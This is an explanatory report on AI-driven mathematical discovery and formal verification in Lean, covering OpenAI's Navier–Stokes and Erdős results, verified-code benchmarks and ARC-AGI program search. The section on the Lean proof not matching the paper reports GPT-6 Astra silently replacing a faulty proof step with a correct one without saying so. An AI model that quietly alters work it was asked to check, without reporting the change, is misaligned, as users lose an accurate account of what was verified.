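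Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that natural-language systems have solved research problems without a proof checker, including some of Erdős's. But it is hard to pick out the correct proofs from the wrong ones. If an agent wrote an English proof for each of the 353 Erdős problems, experts might have to read hundreds of them to find a handful that worked. Lean automatically rejected the unfinished attempts, including those that left the hard step in an unproved lemma or cited an invented result. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the simple agent's success to this feedback and to better language models.

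Replacing the trained prover with a general model while keeping the proof checker also reduces the lag behind end-to-end models. Liu and colleagues point out that their agent can switch to a better language model without new training. A purpose-built prover has to be trained again to benefit from a similar advance.

Lean still can't check whether a theorem is the one a mathematician meant. On Erdős problems 125 and 741, agent D at first found proofs that relied on one meaning of "density". These proofs led the researchers to realise the original wording was ambiguous, and they changed it to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other. The agent then solved the corrected versions.

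## On open mathematical problems, what does formal proof add?

AI systems that work on open problems use Lean at one of two stages. Some search for the proof in Lean itself, so the checker's responses affect what they try next. Others find a proof in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Lean afterwards. Lean can't help with the discovery by then, but it can still show whether the theorem holds.

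AlphaProof Nexus found its nine Erdős solutions by searching in Lean, but most of the better-known results of 2026 seem to have started as ordinary written arguments.

### The written proof usually came first

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI developers ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. At least two of the problems had been open for years before the setters solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. The problems need long arguments in specialised fields, and OpenAI acknowledges that these are hard to check without expert review.

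In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI says the key ingredients of the counterexample came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics.

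People, not Lean, first checked this proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). They also had to tidy it up, and experts say in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the result would have been less convincing without that work. In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that human progress had been slow because people believed the conjecture. If so, the model's advantage came from looking for a counterexample, not from formal proof.

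On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. According to the company's account, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions, people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the results afterwards. The company says that finding the solutions alone used tokens worth about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. noze notes that the Lean files are labelled "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents reviewed them.

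OpenAI's most famous result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, followed the same order in September.

| Result in 2026 | Where the search took place | Lean's role |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős solutions | In Lean | Guided the search and checked the proofs |
| OpenAI's First Proof attempts | Probably in ordinary language | None reported |
| Unit-distance disproof | Probably in ordinary language | None in the first check |
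| OpenAI's ten August results | In ordinary language | Checked the results afterwards |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Probably in ordinary language | Checked the theorem afterwards |

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, modeled as continuous matter rather than individual molecules. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Solutions stay smooth under statements A and B and can break down under C and D.

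OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to have proved statements C and D of the problem. The company began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also answered an easier question, about the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

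OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. One group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, a much weaker model than the one that found it, then formalised and verified the proof in 17 hours. The agents could run code, so some may have used Lean while searching for the proof, but OpenAI describes formalisation as a separate stage.

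The search used about 130 billion output tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that these would cost $6 million to $10 million at the list price of OpenAI's best public model.

The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward, speeding up as it gets thinner. Its energy stays finite because the fast-moving region keeps shrinking. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow very large but nearly cancel, so the outside force needed to drive the flow stays smooth.

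Statements C and D of the Navier-Stokes prize problem explicitly allow a smooth outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* nevertheless questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the problem's terms, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million as a sign of doubt. According to OpenAI's Lean code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever, which is statement C.

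The theorem, as the repository describes it, does not include the claims in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* that the fluid starts from rest and that its velocity becomes unbounded.

Mathematicians accepted the result quickly, although few could follow the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Lean checked the proof, so readers only had to check that the formal theorem matched the Clay statement.

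### The Lean proof does not match the paper

In October, a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge asked whether the Lean code also vouches for the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a much simpler theorem: if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the expression equals 1. They asked the model to turn this argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation. A Lean proof along those lines can look like this:

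```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The theorem is true and Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the argument the user wanted to check was wrong. A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it can succeed by replacing a bad step with a good one, and Lean can't detect the change because it doesn't have the original argument.

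Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 for recovering a function φ from its rate of change F in one fixed direction. The usual method splits F into waves and divides each by a number that can be very small at high frequencies, so φ may be rougher than F. According to the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of φ, but the closest Lean theorem assumes bounds on the first m + 5.

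The two arguments sum over the waves differently. For a wave of frequency k, the division multiplies the bound by roughly k, and each extra derivative of F divides it by roughly k. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms that shrink roughly like 1/k³, and five leave 1/k⁴. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions the terms only need to shrink like a power of 1/k above 2. The paper's sharper estimate may therefore be right, but the Lean code doesn't prove it. The final theorem evidently doesn't depend on that estimate, since Lean accepted a proof without it.

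The other mismatch is in a step showing that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from point to point, and neither bound follows easily from the other. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about operations called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem.

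The study does not claim that the paper is wrong. Two mismatched estimates also don't show how much of the rest matches, though Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more mismatches and expect to find them in OpenAI's Euler proof too. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which seems right.

Their theoretical argument is less relevant to this case because it concerns the worst case across all possible texts. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file. The researchers did so by hand, and GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes when they asked about it.

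One remedy would be to discard the paper and have a model write a new one from the Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would still have to check this translation.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If they did, only the proof that isn't in the paper has a Lean certificate. The article, written after a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, says mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

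### Hundreds of manuscripts, fewer than half formalised

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two relied on that construction. OpenAI says it has formalised 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%.

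The Indian Express does not say whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A sign error that makes a theorem false would stop a faithful formalisation from compiling. If the theorem were true despite the error, a model could fix the error in Lean without reporting it and leave the manuscript uncorrected, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorisation. The 300 certificates therefore don't guarantee that the corresponding manuscripts are free of errors.

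Three withdrawals in a day are also very weak evidence of how many errors remain. Hardly anyone can have read all 722 manuscripts in that time, and specialists will take much longer to check the 419 that have no Lean proofs.

OpenAI announced results in three more areas on 26 October, with different evidence for each. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the mathematical result as a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns solutions of the wave equation. OpenAI says the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company released the manuscript for anyone to examine and explain.

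The computer science result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Checking every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> trials. Roughly, the hypothesis is that every algorithm's running time grows exponentially with n in the worst case. OpenAI claims to have an algorithm that solves these puzzles faster than the hypothesis allows and also counts all their solutions.

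OpenAI published both a manuscript and a Lean proof of this result. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on 27 October that independent examination of the work was still under way. The group examining it includes two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis. The formal statement needs particular care because a theorem about speed depends on how the Lean file defines a computational step. A definition that allowed unlimited work in one step would make every puzzle easy.

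Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's claim that its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills quantum field theories, part of another Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

### True, but is it new, and does anyone understand it?

A Lean certificate does not settle a problem if the formal statement of that problem is wrong. This concern arose in January 2026, when an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes was circulating and Tomas Skrivan looked into it on the Lean community's forum. The claimant said he had used a formal version of the problem from a public repository, which Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated, with many issues.

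A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. In The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of these problems, explains that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Lean proofs of all ten results would not have exposed the mistake, because the theorems were true.

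The formalised results of August 2026 had a milder version of this problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Critics of the August and September results have found missing citations and mismatched arguments, which Lean doesn't check for, but they have not shown that any of the formalised theorems is false.

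More broadly, mathematicians complain that they learn too little from these proofs. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, which it needs because it's unclear from the paper which parts are important and which are routine. Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

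In an October lecture, Terence Tao went further and called the blind pursuit of problem-solving "actively harmful" to mathematics. He thinks failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, so solving a problem too quickly may leave useful approaches unexplored. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, objects that companies are leaving researchers to check an overwhelming number of proofs without pay.

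OpenAI responded in September by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The group can advise on reviewing and explaining results but not on how fast the company pursues them. In October OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, so that the credit can go to the people who explain them. The advisory group recommended publishing results openly with Lean proofs, disclosing how the company chose its problems, and paying experts to analyse the output. It also advised companies against giving selected people early access, the approach OpenAI has taken with the physics proof.

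### More reliable, but not clearly more inventive

The evidence that formal checking improved reliability is much stronger than the evidence that it improved discovery. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were also using AI to study fluid equations. Before OpenAI's work, they proved that a forced version of the Euler equations can break down, and they verified the proof in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that when OpenAI was about to make its announcement, Buckmaster released three results verified in Lean. He held back a fourth, on a variant of Navier–Stokes, because its verification was unfinished. He had strong reasons to publish everything at once, so Lean seems to have affected what he was willing to claim.

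Without a certificate, readers have to work through the argument themselves. In August Alpöge announced a solution to a long-standing problem in geometry, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine the paper was so badly written that it would take a while to check. Alpöge agreed with the criticism. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was no easier to read, but mathematicians were confident in its theorem within two weeks.

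This extra reliability also takes far less time and effort than it used to. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formal proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. Anthropic said in September that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Claude was translating a known proof rather than discovering a new one. For Navier–Stokes, formalisation added 17 hours to an 88-hour search, or about a fifth.

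Lean contributed most clearly to discovery in AlphaProof Nexus, where error messages from Lean guided the search. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes result to a stronger model, thousands of agents and the sharing of ideas between groups. Lean may have helped to train that model, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention it.

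## What does it cost to demand a proof that code is correct?

Developers ship most software after testing it on some inputs, without proving it correct. This makes the added difficulty of a proof easier to measure in software than in mathematics, because researchers can compare how often a model writes working code with how often it also proves the code correct.

### Code, specification and proof

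Verified programming involves three tasks: writing the code, writing a specification (a formal description of what the code should do), and proving that the code meets the specification. For a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, the specification could be this Lean definition, where `xs` is the input and `ys` is the output:

```lean
def IsSortOf (xs ys : List Int) : Prop :=
  ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs
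```

No number in the output must be larger than a number after it, and the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

A weaker specification lets wrong code pass. If the output of a sorting function only has to be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that function out, but one that returns the right number of zeros still passes. Even requiring the same set of values isn't enough, because a faulty function could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. Lean would accept proofs for all three functions, since each meets its specification.

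Automatically written specifications can be so weak that an incorrect program satisfies them. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, in which the task is to calculate the fewest coins needed to win every vote in an election. The specification requires little more than that the answer be at least zero, below an upper limit, and zero in a few easy cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

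### The first scores

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the three tasks separately on 189 short problems in Lean, 108 translated from existing verification benchmarks and 81 adapted from students' coursework. The median program has nine lines and the median specification has four.

The researchers ran the generated code on test cases and checked the proofs in Lean. A generated specification had to accept the same programs as a reference specification. In one problem, a function removes the item at position k of an array, counting from zero, so k must be smaller than the array's size. A specification that required k to be smaller than the size minus one would wrongly exclude the last item. They tried to prove whether specifications matched, but relied mostly on tests.

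CLEVER has 161 problems from HumanEval, a popular set of Python exercises, and grades specifications more strictly. The model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference, all within ten minutes.

| Task | VERINA, OpenAI's o3, one attempt | CLEVER, best system on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the tests | 72.6% | 83.2% |
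| Correct specification | 52.3% | 1.9% |
| Proof that the code is correct | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Whole task | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The large difference in specification scores mainly reflects the grading, because CLEVER required a proof, while VERINA could fall back on tests. The 0.6% score on CLEVER comes from one solved problem, adding two integers. On VERINA, Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 11.2% on proofs in one attempt, and up to 64 rounds of feedback from Lean raised the best score to 20.1%.

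### How the proofs caught up

In *Goedel-Code-Prover* (March 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues presented a small, 8-billion-parameter model trained to break verification tasks into lemmas. They argue that provers trained on mathematics transfer poorly to software. Textbooks are full of informal mathematical proofs, but people rarely explain in ordinary language why a program meets its specification, and each program adds its own definitions.

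The system scores each proposed set of lemmas before trying to prove them. Lean first confirms that the lemmas together imply the goal, and random testing looks for counterexamples to each lemma. If either check fails, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

S = 1 − d̄ / d(G), or zero if that is negative,

where d(G) is the number of logical and program operators in the goal, and d̄ = T · ln Σ exp(dᵢ/T) is a smoothed maximum of the same counts for the lemmas. T controls the amount of smoothing.

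One task is to verify a function that finds the only number appearing once in a list. The goal has 18 operators, and the system splits it into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators. If T is 1, then d̄ = ln(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.3 and the score is 1 − 8.3/18, or about 0.54. Splits into simpler lemmas score higher. Training rewards the model for higher scores, and the finished system uses the score to choose between splits.

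Given both the code and the specification, Goedel-Code-Prover proved the code correct for 68.8% of the problems in VERINA, 54.0% in CLEVER and 62.3% in AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms. No other system in the study exceeded 26% on any of the three benchmarks, but the systems did not have equal computing power.

The choice of Lean also affects these scores. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. Li and colleagues prefer Lean because it shows which goals remain to be proved and gives detailed errors, which a model can use to revise its proof. Ye and colleagues say that solvers handle only some kinds of proof and are hard to debug when they fail.

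In Dafny, by contrast, a solver does much of the proving. Thakur and colleagues note that Claude 3 Opus gave the solver adequate hints for about 68% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a 2024 benchmark. The programs differ from VERINA's, but the result suggests that using Lean accounted for part of the 2025 gap between models' ability to write code and their ability to prove it correct. AlgoVeri states the same problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, which would allow a fairer comparison, but Li and colleagues tested only the Lean versions.

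General agents did better still. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, compared several provers on VERINA, again with the code and specification supplied. They found errors in six of the 189 entries and counted the other 183 separately:

| Prover | Easier problems (106) | Harder problems (77) | Total (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 102 | 57 | 159 |
| Claude Code with Lean skills | 96 | 40 | 136 |
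| Aristotle | 89 | 43 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover, one attempt | 31 | 3 | 34 |

Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds an informal prover and other tools to Claude Code, gained most of its lead on the harder problems. Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write whole proofs, got no feedback from Lean, so its score understates what it could do.

Two of the six faulty entries had the wrong logic in the specification, two had bugs in the code, and two lacked a necessary precondition. Claude Code proposed corrections to all six, and Numina-Lean-Agent then proved five of the corrected entries.

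By October 2026, VERINA could no longer distinguish the best provers because it was too easy. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs Claude Fable 5 as a team of agents that can delegate lemmas to further agents. It resolved all 189 VERINA tasks, all 77 AlgoVeri tasks, and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that worked in its version of Lean. These counts include tasks where it showed that the theorem was false. The researchers did not run the same model with Lean alone, so we don't know how much EasyProver added.

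Two companies report high VERINA scores for their own provers. Harmonic says that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 tasks and resolved 183. The difference implies 23 refutations, which suggests that VERINA had more than six faulty entries. Logical Intelligence claims 100% for Aleph, but that score probably includes refutations or corrected tasks, because at least six entries were faulty.

### Half of the reference specifications were faulty

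Sosso and colleagues then audited all of CLEVER with three general agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

People had written these specifications by hand to avoid loopholes. In 48 of the 80, the error involved a feature of Lean that is easy to get wrong. The most common of these mistakes, in 15 problems, was to write "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a function should return a member of a list whenever the list isn't empty. The correct condition is `xs ≠ [] → result ∈ xs`. If the author writes `xs ≠ [] ∧ result ∈ xs`, the condition is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 specifications lacked necessary brackets, and 21 were based on a misreading of the problem.

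Four tasks, including one of the 80, were impossible because of the material supplied with them. One of the four would require proving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, to show that the program always finishes.

These errors hid most of the agents' progress. Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agent completed 59 of 161 tasks, up from one in 2025. On the 78 feasible tasks with sound references, GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72, or 92.3%. Claude completed 151 of 157 feasible tasks when it worked from its own specifications. This last result is weaker evidence because Claude judged whether those specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected its work.

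Successful proofs often failed to reveal the faults. Claude certified programs for 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification or supporting definition, including 13 of the 17 where the fault made the specification too weak but only 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues found many more faults by comparing two specifications of the same problem than by trying to prove programs correct.

### From short functions to real code

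VERINA and CLEVER use programs written in Lean, where whole numbers can be as large as necessary. Most real programs store them in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits, for example, can't hold a number above 255. The average of 200 and 100 fits, but a program that adds them first will fail if it stores the sum, 300, in eight bits. A proof about the real program has to rule out such failures as well as show that the answer is right.

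Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test, AEGIS, from programs in Rust, a language widely used for systems software:

1. A model writes a Rust solution to a problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the program into Lean, including every operation that could overflow or read outside a list.
3. The pipeline runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps the program only if it passes the tests and the outputs match.
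4. Another model writes statements about the program, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute them.

Of the 2,356 problems attempted, 2,045 (87%) produced a usable program. Programs with features the pipeline can't handle, such as hash tables, were excluded beforehand, so its coverage of ordinary Rust is much lower than 87%.

EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%, with 30 minutes for each. All of these programs pass their tests, so this result directly measures the gap between working code and proved code. The success rate fell from 66.7% on easy problems to 37.6% on hard ones, and was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but 31.0% for explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false because a model wrote them, although those for which random testing found a counterexample had been removed.

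The proofs are also much longer than the programs:

| Program | Lines of Rust | Lines in the Lean proof file | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of XORs over all subsets | 19 | 412 | The exact answer |
| Reshaping a matrix | 50 | 366 | The exact answer |
| Sorting even and odd positions separately | 67 | 336 | The program finishes and returns a list of the right length |
| Merge sort | 66 | No proof found | The program finishes without an error |

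The theorem about even and odd positions doesn't require the output to be sorted, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. EasyProver couldn't even prove that the merge sort program always finishes without an error. The percentage of statements proved therefore overestimates the share of programs fully proved correct.

Evidence from larger projects is more limited. NTP4VC contains 600 logical conditions taken from existing verification projects. General models had previously proved fewer than 2% of them, while EasyProver proved 588 and disproved nine. But each condition is only one piece of a project, and people had already written the project's specification.

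None of these tests requires a system to specify and verify a whole repository, where many functions depend on one another. People have done this for a few important systems, but it takes a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took more than 20 person-years.

### What the guarantee costs now

In the CLEVER audit, Claude's median attempt at writing a program or a specification cost $0.25 and took 83 seconds, while its median attempt at a proof cost $1.17 and took almost seven minutes. Adding these medians gives about $1.67 for a program with a specification and a proof, nearly seven times the price of the program alone. Proof attempts that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each.

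Human work on a specification costs far more than a proof attempt. CLEVER reports an average of 25 minutes to write each specification and 15 minutes to review it. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, that is $40 per specification, or about 34 times the median price of a proof attempt. Half of the specifications were still faulty after review.

Models make specifications much easier to write, but they can't always tell what the user meant. One CLEVER problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems, it produced 290 specifications, only 15 of which were provably equivalent to their reference specifications. Some of the references were wrong, but someone still has to choose between the readings.

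This work can also improve the code. Ye and colleagues found that models wrote correct programs more often when they received the reference specification along with the English description.

Requiring a proof now lowers the success rate on short functions only slightly. In 2025 the best system proved 14 CLEVER programs correct. Even if all 14 were among the 78 sound tasks, that would be 18% of them, compared with 92.3% in 2026. Dropping the proof requirement could therefore raise the success rate on those tasks by at most about eight points, and most of the added difficulty is in getting the specification right. For the Rust programs, the proofs themselves are still a major obstacle.

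## How has program search fared on the ARC-AGI puzzles?

An ARC puzzle gives the correct output for only a few inputs, and the solver has to work out the rule. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. They require only ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or factual knowledge.

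In the format described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, a puzzle has two or more worked examples, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts to produce the output grid for a new input, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong. The original collection, ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, share this format, but ARC-AGI-2 puzzles more often require the solver to apply several rules in sequence. ARC Prize, the organisation behind both, runs a yearly competition on them.

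### One puzzle, solved twice

The puzzle below adapts an illustration from *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026). The digit 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 4 for yellow.

```text
Example 1, input    Example 1, output
0 1 1 1 0           0 1 1 1 0
0 1 0 1 0           0 1 4 1 0
0 1 1 1 0           0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 2           0 0 0 0 2

Example 2, input    Example 2, output
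1 1 1 1             1 1 1 1
1 0 0 1             1 4 4 1
1 1 1 1             1 1 1 1

New input           Correct output
1 0 1 0 0           1 0 1 0 0
1 0 1 1 1           1 0 1 1 1
1 1 1 0 1           1 1 1 4 1
0 0 1 1 1           0 0 1 1 1
```

To solve it by induction, a system writes a program and runs it on the examples. One plausible program turns a black cell yellow if its row has blue somewhere on both sides of it. This reproduces both example outputs, but on the new input it also fills two black cells in the second column, which are open at the top. A better program checks whether a black cell connects to the edge of the grid:

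```python
def solve(grid):
    outside = flood_from_edge(grid, colour=0)
    return [[4 if cell == 0 and (r, c) not in outside else cell
             for c, cell in enumerate(row)]
            for r, row in enumerate(grid)]
```

Here `flood_from_edge` collects every black cell connected to the edge through other black cells. The remaining black cells are in holes and turn yellow. Both programs fit the examples, so a solver might use its two attempts to submit both outputs. This ambiguity also helps explain why Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found programs that fit the examples for many puzzles that their system then got wrong.

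To solve a puzzle by transduction, a network reads the digits of the examples and the new input, then produces the digits of the answer one by one. It doesn't have to write out the rule, which helps when a rule is easy to see but hard to code. But without a program to run on the examples, the system has no simple way to discard a bad answer before submitting it.

### Too many programs to try

For years, the leading approach to ARC-AGI-1 was a brute-force search through a library of operations, guided by rules of thumb. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), scores were roughly 20–30% before neural networks raised them above 40% in 2024.

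The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. Das and colleagues designed a language with 22 operations, which allows 484 two-step programs and more than five million five-step programs. If each operation also needs one of ten colours, the number of five-step programs passes 500 billion. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a language with 91 functions, which allows over six billion five-step programs, not counting colour choices.

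Leaving operations out shrinks the search but reduces coverage, and ARC-AGI-2 makes this trade-off worse because its puzzles tend to need longer programs.

### Networks win the 2024 competition

Large language models offered a way around this explosion, since they can suggest likely programs without working through all the unlikely ones. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the examples, had the model revise promising failures, and used the programs that fitted the examples to produce answers. He reported scoring 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Because Python can express practically any ARC rule, the main problem shifted from coverage to whether the model would come up with the right program.

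That October, Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argued that deep learning was not enough and that program synthesis could supply what was missing. But the team that won that year's competition, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with a neural network that predicted grids directly. They relied on test-time training, which turns each puzzle into a short course of practice. For the hole-filling puzzle, it might work like this:

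1. Hide the output of Example 2 and have the network predict it from Example 1, then swap the two.
2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating the grids or exchanging colours, so that holes in a red shape turn green, for instance.
3. Adjust the network's weights until its predictions on these puzzles improve.
4. Use the adjusted network to predict the output for the new input.

The ARChitects then chose between candidate answers by checking the probability the network assigned to each one across several altered versions of the puzzle. A wrong answer may get a high probability in one orientation but a low one in another.

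The MindsAI team scored slightly higher, at 55.5%, but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. Competition entries had under 12 hours to attempt 100 private puzzles on one modest graphics processor, without internet access. These rules excluded GPT-4o, so Greenblatt's 50% and the ARChitects' 53.5% come from different puzzles and very different computing conditions.

Program search did better on ARC Prize's separate leaderboard for systems that could use commercial models. Jeremy Berman, who evolved programs with a language model, ranked first. Researchers from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on the same leaderboard with test-time training. Their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), reports that adding program synthesis to their network improved its performance.

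Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues made the most informative comparison that year in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which won the competition's top paper prize. They trained two networks of the same design on the same problems, one to write programs and one to predict outputs directly. The networks solved noticeably different puzzles. Programs did better on puzzles that needed precise calculation, such as counting the cells in each shape, or a combination of several ideas. Direct prediction did better where the rule depended on fuzzier visual judgement, such as cleaning up a noisy picture. Their combined system looked for a program first and predicted the grid directly if it found none that fitted.

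### NVARC and its synthetic puzzles

Scores fell sharply in 2025 on ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's competition methods scored only in the low single digits, and large commercial models at first did little better. ARC Prize had tested the puzzles on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, put the average tester's score at 60%.

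NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, competing as NVARC, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03% on the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. They built on the ARChitects' design from the year before. NVIDIA describes their network as a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The team trained it further on each test puzzle and combined it with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, an even smaller network.

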